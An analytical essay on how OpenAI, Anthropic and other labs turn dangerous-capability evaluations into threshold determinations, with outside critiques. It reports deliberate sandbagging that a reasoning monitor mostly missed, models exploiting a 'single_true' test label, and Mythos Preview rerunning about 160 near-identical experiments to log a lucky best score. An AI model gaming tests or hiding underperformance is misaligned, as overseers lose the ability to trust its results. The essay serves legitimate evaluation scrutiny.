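OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives enough detail to follow a designation from scores to verdict. In biology, OpenAI's hypothesis is that novices trying to make a known weapon mostly get stuck on laboratory skills, especially the kind that people pick up by practice and rarely write down. It therefore gave the model four tests of laboratory troubleshooting:

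| Test | Cut-off | Source of the cut-off | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | 31% | about the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Unwritten knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | the experts' most common answers | 63.33% | 90.00% |
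| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counted the model as above the cut-off on three of the four tests. That count matches the last column, but the column before it has only two scores above their cut-offs. The difference comes from the multiple-choice test, where the model refused or sidestepped many questions. OpenAI counts a refusal as a success because a model trained to refuse may well know the answer.

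The gap between 63.33% and 90% on the 60-question test comes from the 16 questions the model refused to answer. The model would have had to know the answers to 10 of them to reach the cut-off, which seems likely given that it got 38 of the other 44 right. Leaving out the refused questions would give a score of 86%, also above the cut-off. OpenAI's choice is therefore defensible, but the third "above" still depends on an assumption about questions the model did not answer.

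The cut-offs are less firm than they look. With only 12 experts, the 80th percentile depends mostly on how well the third- and fourth-best happened to do. Three of the tests compare the model with a strong individual, while the fourth compares it with a consensus, which is usually harder to beat. All four measure what the model can do alone, but the capability threshold is about what a novice can do with its help.

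OpenAI also suspected that the last two tests in the table were becoming saturated and was considering retiring them. Retiring them would leave one test with a score far above its cut-off and one with a score below. The system card does not explain why a test on which the model scores 48%, or 63% at most, would be near saturation. Perhaps some questions have no clear answer.

OpenAI describes the result in three ways in the same document. It opens the section on dangerous capabilities by stating its determination that Astra "reaches" the High level. It then writes that it is "treating" Astra as High. Further down, it concludes that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and adds that laboratory studies with volunteers might change the conclusion. The third description is the most accurate, but it comes last, so a reader who skims the document may miss it.

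The November card for the next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, again uses firm wording in its summary. OpenAI determined that both models "meet" the High threshold in biology, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz also noted that scores on the High-level biology tests had fallen slightly since September, so better results cannot explain the confident wording.

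### Ruling out Critical in biology

A model reaches Critical in biology if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of engineering or synthesising a dangerous agent without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment. OpenAI ruled out Critical capability for Astra with four tests of biological prediction, three of them new. The table gives the better of the two results where OpenAI also tested a version of the model trained not to refuse.

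| What the model predicts | Cut-off | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell package | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Which cells bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| How a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | not given |

OpenAI wrote that setting a cut-off was "difficult" for each of the three new tests. It called its cut-offs preliminary and said they drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It did not publish the experts' answers, so readers cannot tell whether most of them wanted 0.60 for the protein test or 0.60 is the middle of a wide spread. Astra missed every cut-off by a fair margin, so a modest change to any of them would probably not have altered the result.

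The reasoning from those results is weaker. OpenAI concluded that Astra need not be treated as Critical because none of the four results was "above the Critical threshold". But the tests have only indicative thresholds. The Critical threshold describes what a person or a machine could do in the world, so no score can be above it. Treating the two kinds of threshold as the same makes a judgment look like a measurement.

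The tests also cover only one half of the definition. They measure skill at designing new biology, which an expert might well need to create a novel threat. Under the other half, a model would be Critical if it synthesised a known agent from start to finish without human help, which would not require designing anything new. OpenAI listed laboratory automation among the bottlenecks it wanted to monitor, but none of the four tests measures it. The next card included it as an exploratory test. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes this test as measuring how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could complete by itself.

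SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra before its release. It found that Astra was the first model it had tested to generate workable protein designs within the limits on time and computing power. On other tests, including one of knowledge about human pathogens, Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published these findings but did not say how it had weighed them against its own design tests, which showed little progress.

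The difficulty of detecting deliberate underperformance also affects every rule-out in the card. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert underperformance reliably. Because OpenAI had ordered the behaviour, the result is no evidence that Astra held back in the biology tests, but a low score is now weaker evidence of inability than it was a year ago.

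One test that OpenAI was retiring shows how hard a low score can be to interpret. In each task, the model had to find the one protein among five that would bind to a target, without knowing that there was only one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra 0.0%. Picking one protein at random would be right about a fifth of the time, so if the scoring was simple accuracy, 0.0% reflects how the model approached the task more than what it knew. OpenAI had also noticed that some interim versions worked out the number of correct answers from a label in the test software, "single_true", which would have raised scores for reasons unrelated to biology.

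Mowshowitz doubted that the GPT-6.2 models deserved a Critical designation in biology but was not confident. The published evidence probably doesn't support a much firmer conclusion.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

In cybersecurity, OpenAI moved from a precautionary designation to a positive determination in less than four weeks. A model reaches Critical in this category if, without human intervention, it can produce zero-day exploits (working attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) "of all severity levels" against many well-protected critical systems in real use. It also qualifies if, given a general instruction, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

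On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, citing expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it now believed Astra "meets" the threshold. OpenAI had gathered new evidence between the two announcements, and this is the clearest case of the company changing its wording because it had learned more.

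The benchmarks alone would not have been enough. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. But OpenAI thought exposure to old vulnerabilities during training might have inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new version of the benchmark from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it and, during the test, found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

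The most persuasive evidence came from experiments on real software. OpenAI's specialists had Astra work alone on a widely used browser and an operating system, and were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The specialists then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public release and asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

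People still had to judge whether this met the threshold. The definition refers to "many" critical systems and "all severity levels", while the card describes two successful experiments of this kind. The definition also requires that this happen "without human intervention", but in the browser experiment a person noticed the missing protections and had the model resume work. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the threshold uses the phrase "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy.

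Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found evidence both for and against a Critical designation. The system card reports that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest real-world challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that some of its attacks worked on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top tier. OpenAI could reasonably have argued from those results that Astra was below Critical, but it published them and made the designation anyway.

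Later evidence from outside the company supports the decision. Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether models could mount new attacks on a hardened corporate network, which bears directly on the second half of the definition. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed all of them.

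The designation delayed work on Astra and required another judgment, about whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what adequate safeguards would be, which it had not yet done. The company expected to revise the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release. It then decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Only a summary of the report behind that decision is public. OpenAI keeps the full version private, partly because attackers could use it.

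### Self-improvement and a cut-off without a number

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its impact is like giving every researcher at the company a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One of the tests uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41). OpenAI wrote that this was below its cut-off for High, without giving the cut-off.

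That omission matters more than most because OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about its next model. Eleven weeks later, it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold and that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first such model it was deploying externally, which does not rule out stronger models inside the company. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for "admitting this rather than dodging".

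### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind's framework distinguishes a test score from a determination about a model's status. Its alert thresholds are meant to warn the company before a model becomes dangerous between rounds of testing, and reaching one does not by itself change the model's status.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is an early example. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the capability threshold. The company thought later versions might reach the capability threshold within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

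No second, higher score marked the capability threshold. Google DeepMind's framework at the time described it as a model helping with high-impact attacks enough to cut the attackers' costs by a factor of ten or more. The tests counted how many hacking challenges a model could solve, which does not convert into a cost saving. Once a model had reached the alert threshold, only specialists' judgment could determine whether it had also reached the capability threshold. They had to consider which parts of an attack are expensive and whether the model helped with those.

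The two companies could therefore report opposite conclusions from the same results. Under Google DeepMind's approach, Astra's biology scores might have led to an alert and a statement that the model was below the threshold, while OpenAI might have classified Gemini 2.5 Pro as a model "treated as High".

Google DeepMind's practice reveals more about what the company believes, because the company has to say whether the model has reached the capability threshold. OpenAI's practice gives more protection if the company's belief is wrong. Both can become less useful over time. People may stop taking an alert seriously if model after model sets it off and the company always concludes that the threshold hasn't been reached, and a precaution that the company never revisits no longer indicates how dangerous the model is.

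### What a purely numerical rule settles

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, tried to leave less room for discretion. In its August 2025 risk management framework, it made some conditions for release purely numerical. Its models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as those about biological weapons. They were also to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

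A rule like this lets anyone with the model, the questions and the scoring method check whether the company followed it. It also stops managers under pressure to release a model from deciding that 6% is close enough to 5%, whereas Anthropic could decide what counted as close to 2.8.

But setting these numbers also took judgment, at an earlier stage where fewer people will notice it. Somebody chose 1 in 20, and somebody decided that a model may be dishonest in 49% of cases on a test of honesty. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, a person who tried 14 times would more likely than not get at least one, so whether 5% is safe depends on how persistent attackers are and how much one answer helps them. Both numbers also describe how a model behaves with its training and safeguards in place, so a model could meet the 1 in 20 limit while knowing everything an attacker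 needs. This may be part of why Stelling and colleagues scored xAI's definition of its risk tolerance so low, despite the figures.

Under a numerical rule, whether Astra was High would depend on how the rule combined its four biology results. Astra would be High if one test above its cut-off were enough, but not if all four were required. If the rule required a majority, Astra would be High if refusals counted as right, which puts three of the four results above their cut-offs, but not if they counted as wrong, which puts only two above. Each of these rules is objective once written down, but the scores give no basis for choosing among them. A good reason to have a fixed rule is that it stops a company from choosing after it has seen the results.

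### Stein-Perlman's objection and the later cards

In June 2025, Stein-Perlman argued that companies' evaluation reports mostly do not support the companies' claims. His main complaint was that models often did well on the tests, in biology sometimes better than experts, yet the companies concluded that the models were safe without explaining why such results indicated safety or what result would have changed their minds.

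He applied a similar standard to OpenAI's first High designation. A High model is supposed to have strong protection against theft, but in *ChatGPT Agent* he pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it claimed to meet its own security standard. He thought the standard was so vague that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". He also wrote that OpenAI did not seem to measure autonomy, although autonomy appeared to be the main ability that would trigger its safeguards against misaligned models. This is a fair criticism of precaution in general, because treating a model as dangerous protects people only if the safeguards work. Readers of the July 2025 card had little means of checking whether they did.

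OpenAI's later cards answer part of this. The Astra card gives a cut-off and its source for every biology test, explains why OpenAI was dropping some tests, and describes outside testers' results even where they weigh against the company's conclusion. It also discusses misalignment at length. According to Stein-Perlman, the ChatGPT agent card had said nothing about it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) goes further by putting the tests OpenAI used to assess each threshold and "additional informational assessments" under separate headings, so a reader can at least see which results were supposed to count.

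His central complaint still applies to the Astra card. OpenAI says that Astra scored above the cut-offs on three of four biology tests and should "thus" be treated as High. It does not say whether two would have been enough, or what a laboratory study would have to find for the company to withdraw the designation.

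## The survey of sixteen Anthropic employees on Claude Opus 4.6

By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had almost no useful test scores left for judging whether the model could automate AI research, although it and OpenAI still had scores to debate in biology. Anthropic asked sixteen of its technical staff whether the model could replace a junior colleague, and wrote in the system card that its determination "rests primarily" on their answers.

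A model would cross Anthropic's AI R&D-4 capability threshold if it could "fully automate the work" of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Anthropic watched for this because models that do AI research could speed up progress so much that the company's methods of assessing risk stopped working, and because the same skill might be an early sign that a model could do dangerous things on its own. A model over the threshold needed ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had. Anthropic would also have to describe the main risks of the model pursuing its own aims and explain how the company had reduced them.

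This wording is more concrete than "significantly help" because Anthropic employs such researchers and knows what their work involves. It does not specify how much scaffolding (the software and tools that support a model) to assume when judging what the model could do.

### The tests Opus 4.6 had outgrown

Anthropic used to rely on automated tests to rule out that a model had reached this threshold. In its first suite, a model has to improve machine-learning code, for example by making a small program run as fast as possible. Opus 4.6 made that program 427 times faster, and Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model also sped up a program for training a small language model by 34 times, compared with 4 times for an expert's solution. It fell short on the hardest versions of two tasks, forecasting a time series and writing a compiler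 for an unfamiliar programming language. Despite these two failures, Anthropic declared the suite saturated or close to it and said it would stop using it.

The second suite consists mostly of scaled-down versions of research projects that Anthropic's staff have worked on. A model that could not do most of them would not meet the standard for an entry-level researcher, so a score below the cut-off of 0.6 would have ruled out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. It scored 0.613, which under Anthropic's rule called for closer scrutiny but did not show that it had crossed the threshold.

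In its February risk report, Anthropic disclosed that the 0.6 cutoff was based on the judgment of the person who designed the suite. Each task's weight was also based on a judgment of how good the task was and how well it covered the skills that matter. Another team could reproduce the model's score of 0.613 but not the choice of cutoff. If the designer had chosen 0.65, Anthropic could have used the suite to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold, and might not have needed the survey.

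### The majority rule for Opus 4.5

Anthropic had faced the same difficulty three months earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 had saturated most of the first suite and scored 0.604 on the second, just above the cut-off. Anthropic had included a staff survey in its May 2025 system card for Opus 4, but with Opus 4.5 it began using the survey as part of its case that the model had not reached the threshold.

Eighteen employees took part, most of them among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. According to Anthropic, each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks, kept notes, and then estimated how much it raised their productivity. The company decided that it would rule out the threshold if fewer than half of the participants believed the model could completely automate a junior researcher and the median estimate of the productivity boost was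 below three times.

The model easily met both conditions. The median participant reported a 100% improvement. Two described the model as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats, but none of the eighteen believed it had crossed the threshold.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected to the rule rather than to the result. He pointed out that if even a quarter of the employees thought the model could do a junior researcher's job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could. Anthropic's rule would still have ruled the model out even if eight of the eighteen employees, or seven in a survey of sixteen, had said yes.

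He was right about this. A majority rule makes sense for choosing between two options when a mistake either way would do similar harm. Here the company needed to know whether the minority might be correct. If seven experienced researchers had watched a model do a colleague's whole job, it would be hard to dismiss them because nine others had not.

Greenblatt still agreed that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but he would have been much less sure with only the system card. He also relied on other evidence, including the steady progress from earlier models and METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete. He suggested that Anthropic publish the exact questions, give staff more than a week or two with a model before asking them, and lower the share of yes answers that would count as a warning. He also thought Anthropic was probably evaluating its models better than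 its competitors were.

### The questionnaire and the first answers

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the majority rule. It wrote that it had no prespecified cut-off but would "broadly expect" many yes answers, across most or all areas of its research, if a model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic also drew the sixteen participants from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, instead of mainly from the heaviest users. It explained in a footnote that heavy users can give an exaggerated picture because their work may be unusually easy to automate, but that people who use a model less have less basis for an opinion. This change makes the survey hard to compare with the one for Opus 4.5. The mean estimate of the productivity boost fell from 220% for Opus 4.5 to 152% for Opus 4.6, and the change in participants is a more likely reason than a worse model.

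METR, which reviewed the relevant part of the risk report that spring, saw the list of questions. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes some of the wording. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and staff were told at the start that it was "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4", the safety level that Anthropic associated with the threshold. The central question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an employee at L4, the company's entry-level grade, within three months and with modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. This question appeared in a table labelled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

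The opening line is even-handed because it mentions both ruling the level in and ruling it out. METR did not consider it inappropriate to tell staff the survey's purpose. The label on the table is worse because it gives the expected answer along with the question. METR described the framing as a minor issue that might have led some employees to understate the model's abilities.

Eleven of the sixteen chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three thought the replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible with existing tools.

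Anthropic then contacted those five directly, because several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes. Some had said, for instance, that the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that "in all cases" the respondents had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It found no sign of strong pressure, but worried that an employee might feel more pushed towards a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. Even if every conversation was neutral, the follow-up would have been skewed, because Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied danger. The number of yes answers could therefore only fall. If one of the eleven who answered no had misread the question, perhaps by imagining a senior researcher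 instead of a junior one, nobody would have found out. Contacting all sixteen, or a random few from each group, would have avoided this with little extra work.

One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". This is Anthropic's interpretation, though it may well be right. The company counted the response as a no, writing in the risk report that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". METR more accurately reported that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up, and one did not directly answer.

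Anthropic reported the survey more fully in the system card than in the risk report. It gave the split of eleven, three and two in the body of the system card, near the end of more than 200 pages. The summary near the front said that none of the sixteen believed the model could fully automate such a role, even with near-future scaffolding. A paragraph later, Anthropic added that some respondents thought this would already be true "given sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tooling". The risk report left out the first answers.

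### Why sixteen noes are weak evidence

Even if all sixteen employees had chosen the lowest answer from the start, the survey would have revealed little about how likely it was that Opus 4.6 could do the job. If each of them had privately put the chance at 30%, all of them would have ticked "<50%". Anthropic could then have truthfully reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, even though each saw a 30% chance that the company was about to have a model that could replace its junior researchers.

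A few invented groups show how much the form conceals:

| What the sixteen privately believe | Average probability | Number above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All say 1% | 1% | 0 |
| All say 30% | 30% | 0 |
| All say 49% | 49% | 0 |
| Fourteen say 1%, two say 60% | about 8% | 2 |

The first three groups produce identical results, although their beliefs range from near certainty that the model falls short to even odds. The fourth group's results look the most alarming, but its members are much less worried on average than those in the second or third. A survey like this can therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

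Nearly all the probabilities that matter for a safety decision also fall between 0% and 50%, since precautions can be worthwhile even below 1%. An employee who thought the chance was 20% could not have recorded that on this form.

The small number of respondents adds a separate uncertainty. If the sixteen had been a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff and all had given a firm no, up to about 17% of the staff could still have disagreed. With 17% disagreeing, sixteen people picked at random would all say no about one time in twenty (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). A larger sample would have shown more precisely how many employees were above 50%, but not whether the rest were at 1% or 49%. METR therefore treated the sample size as a minor issue and the missing low answers as a significant one.

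The first answers are also hard to dismiss by the standards people had proposed for the earlier survey. Under the majority rule for Opus 4.5, five out of sixteen (31%) would have been low enough to rule the threshold out without follow-up, but on Greenblatt's argument it would have been strong evidence of a substantial chance that the model was over the threshold. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether one trusts the five private conversations.

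METR also doubted that staff could answer such questions accurately, citing its own randomised trials of how AI affects software developers. In the trial it published in July 2025, experienced developers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. Nobody knows which way Anthropic's employees erred, but if they erred in the same direction, they overrated Opus 4.6, and ruling the threshold out was safer than it looked.

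The respondents had to forecast what the model could do after three months of work on its scaffolding, which was even harder than judging its current abilities. METR was especially sceptical of such forecasts from people who had not used a model much. The fast-program test shows why these forecasts are difficult. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic took this as a hint that its tools, rather than the model itself, may be limiting performance.

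### What depended on the answer

The safeguards on Opus 4.6 depended little on the survey's result. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for each future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on close calls about the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, according to a later revision of the system card. The report and the ASL-3 security already in place were together meant to provide what the threshold would have required. Anthropic explained that the case for ruling the threshold out was "more tenuous than for any previous model", that it was in a gray zone, and that it expected models in the near future could cross the threshold.

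The survey mattered more in the risk report, where Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". That report covers a broader question, whether a model could automate the research needed to advance whole fields such as energy, weapons or AI itself. Evidence about junior researchers is reasonable to use here, because a model that cannot replace a junior researcher at Anthropic is unlikely to replace the entire research staff. But Anthropic was less cautious than in the system card, where it had said that the margin to the threshold was unclear. It wrote in the body of the risk report that Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" full automation, and in the summary table that it was "far from" it. The risk report's threshold is higher, so a larger margin is plausible, but "far from" is a stronger claim than the one in the body, and both rest on the same evidence.

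Anthropic had better evidence than the survey. It had reviewed how staff used Opus 4.6 in their daily work and found many real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures are directly relevant to a threshold that requires a model to do the whole job, and they do not depend on anyone's forecast. The system card covers them in one short paragraph, without a count or an example. METR received examples of the model's mistakes privately and said that they and other internal material provided meaningful additional evidence that the risk was lower.

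### METR's verdict

In its summary of 8 May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low, but concluded that the evidence in the risk report was "inadequate to establish this". If METR had relied on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. It was uncertain about Anthropic's inference that the risk was therefore low, because AI could greatly accelerate progress without automating everything. Research might move much faster if models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people only chose the direction, even though the models would still fail a test of full automation. METR also thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early warning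 for other fields, but noted that Anthropic had not defended this assumption and wanted an explicit argument for it.

METR based its agreement on outside evidence, including its own tests of the model. By spring, the public had also been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. This is good evidence, better than the survey. But the public use came after the release, so Anthropic could not have relied on it when it made its determination in February. METR's agreement shows that Anthropic was probably right, but not that the reasons Anthropic published at the time were good enough.

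METR recommended that Anthropic add an answer option close to "very low", such as "<1% chance", or let people write any percentage. It also recommended surveying more people, reporting how long each had used the model and in what form, and dropping the wording that suggests the expected result. METR suggested looking at evidence other than opinion too, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power over time and how much it spends on the various inputs to AI research. Nuclear regulators use much more extensive procedures to collect probability estimates from experts, but METR's proposals would have required very little effort from Anthropic.

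Anthropic saw the criticisms before publication, and METR released two versions of its review. The original covers the risk report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version accounts for two corrections METR expected Anthropic to make: stating that one respondent never directly answered, and describing the scaffolding improvements as "modest". Without "modest", the result sounded slightly stronger, as if staff had ruled out replacement even with ambitious new tools. METR recommended that readers use the original. The updated version keeps METR's other objections and its verdict, because the corrections would make the description of the survey accurate but would not make the survey more informative.

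### The case for asking staff, and the surveys that followed

Companies still have reason to survey their employees. Anthropic argued in the Opus 4.5 system card that building a representative set of research tasks could cost more than measuring a model's effect on real work inside the company, and give a worse answer. Automated tests mostly cover tasks of a few hours with a clear goal. Researchers also see how a model performs over a week when the goal is vague, the instructions change halfway and someone has to decide what matters. Staff who used Opus 4.6 reported weaknesses in this kind of work, saying that it struggled to revise its plans, lost track of large bodies of code and had poor "taste" in finding simple solutions.

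Outsiders make a similar case. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* summarises a proposal for 14 ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research. These include staff surveys, because tests saturate quickly and do not measure how much of the work AI is doing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* goes further and calls a careful survey of employees, managers and leaders one of the best available ways to assess how much AI speeds up a company's work, especially for models that the public cannot use. It criticises Anthropic for disclosing almost nothing about how it conducts its surveys, and says that a third party would ideally conduct them across several companies.

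METR and Redwood Research disagree about whom to survey. METR wanted a larger sample, while Redwood Research would rather hear from people who have thought hard about forecasting AI than from an unbiased sample of staff. Anthropic asked the sixteen employees a single question that combined two, and separating them resolves part of the disagreement. The first is whether a model can do a junior researcher's work today. Respondents can answer that from experience, and the more kinds of research they cover, the better. The second is whether the model could do that work after three months of improvements. That is a forecast, for which a few well-informed people may be more useful than a large group.

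METR's review came too late to influence the next survey. For Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model, Anthropic surveyed eighteen people:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18, mostly heavy users | 16, from a wider range of roles | 18 |
| Rule for reading the result | fewer than half say yes, and median boost below 3 times | none | none given |
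| First answers: already a replacement | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| First answers: possible within three months | not reported | 3 said likely | 4 gave it a 50% chance |
| Follow-up | none reported | with the five who differed | none |

This time Anthropic published the initial answers as the result. It said it suspected the numbers "would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6, but it did not hold one. Publishing them was more open than reporting that nobody believed the threshold was met, since readers can see the five dissenting answers and judge for themselves. However, Anthropic used the Opus 4.6 conversations, which METR had questioned, as grounds for discounting answers it had not checked.

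The share of worried first answers also barely changed between the two models, from five of sixteen for Opus 4.6 to five of eighteen for Mythos Preview, although Mythos Preview was much more capable. The two surveys had different participants and answer options, so the comparison is rough. Even so, a survey that gives similar results for two such different models is probably not measuring capability very well.

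Anthropic gave the survey less weight for Mythos Preview, which it was judging against a new threshold based on the pace of AI progress. It wrote that the main reason for its determination was that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and called this "a qualitative judgment made by our Responsible Scaling Officer". The officer based it on conversations with employees and on watching how research was going. Anthropic admitted that these grounds were hard to show to outsiders, and published examples of the model's failures to give some idea of them. In one, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best.

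Readers cannot check such a judgment, or tell from a few chosen failures how often the model fails. But they know whose opinion it is and roughly where it came from. The earlier assessment of Opus 4.6 was just as personal, but it appeared as a count of zero out of sixteen, which looks like a measurement.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 included a longer survey, again about Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz noted in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the card, that staff now gave separate answers for different kinds of work. Most did not expect Mythos Preview to fully replace a junior researcher. They thought it would probably manage week-long tasks with clear goals, and were almost evenly divided on whether it would manage week-long tasks with vague ones. These answers are still opinions, but they show that staff disagreed most about a kind of task that someone could turn into a test.

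## Whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace of progress

A model can speed up AI research a great deal without replacing a single researcher. In 2026 Anthropic began using a threshold that allows for this, because it concerns the pace of progress and not what one model can do alone. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July. Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

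1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to be progressing twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The faster pace is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

METR calls this Anthropic's "early warning threshold". If models improve twice as fast, the company has half as long to test each new level of ability and prepare safeguards for it.

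To check whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, people have to decide what to count as progress, which earlier period to compare it with, and how much of the change to credit to AI. The threshold requires these judgments even though its number makes it look much easier to check than "significantly help".

### How the wording changed

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy also included a doubling. It set a threshold for models that could dramatically accelerate AI development, which it defined as two years' worth of progress in one. It measured progress in effective computing power, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year on average from early 2018 to early 2024. Two years of progress at that rate is 35 × 35, so the threshold was roughly a thousandfold increase in a single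 year.

That definition required some rough estimates, but it gave the dates. The July 2026 wording replaces the average with the fastest sustained rate, which makes the threshold harder to reach. It also replaces the dates with the period before AI contributed much to AI research, and people can disagree about when that period ended. Programmers were already using AI tools in 2024. If the baseline period runs too late, it includes some of the acceleration the threshold is meant to detect, and the measured speed-up is too small.

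The word "plausibly", however, lowers the standard of proof. Anthropic does not have to show that AI caused the acceleration, only that AI is a reasonable explanation for it.

| Part of the threshold | What someone can measure | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in capabilities | scores on benchmarks | whether those benchmarks represent ability in general |
| The current pace | the slope of a trend through the scores | which models to include and how to scale the scores |
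| The earlier pace | the slope over a chosen period | which period to choose |
| The part due to AI | growth in computing power and staff | how much of the remaining change AI explains |

Anthropic measures progress with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. A combined index helps with saturation because harder benchmarks can still measure progress after models master the easier ones. But the choice of benchmarks affects the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation of why the two indexes differ. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch's.

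A more basic problem is that the measured change in pace depends on the scale of the index. Suppose that three models, released a year apart, score 130, 145 and 174. The gains are 15 and 29 points, so progress was 1.93 times as fast in the second year. Taking the logarithm of each score would leave the models in the same order, but progress would then be only 1.67 times as fast. A benchmark can show which model is better, but to say that progress has doubled, analysts also have to assume that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.

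### The August report in public and in private

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic was comparing its pace with how fast the work would go without AI, and that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production software.

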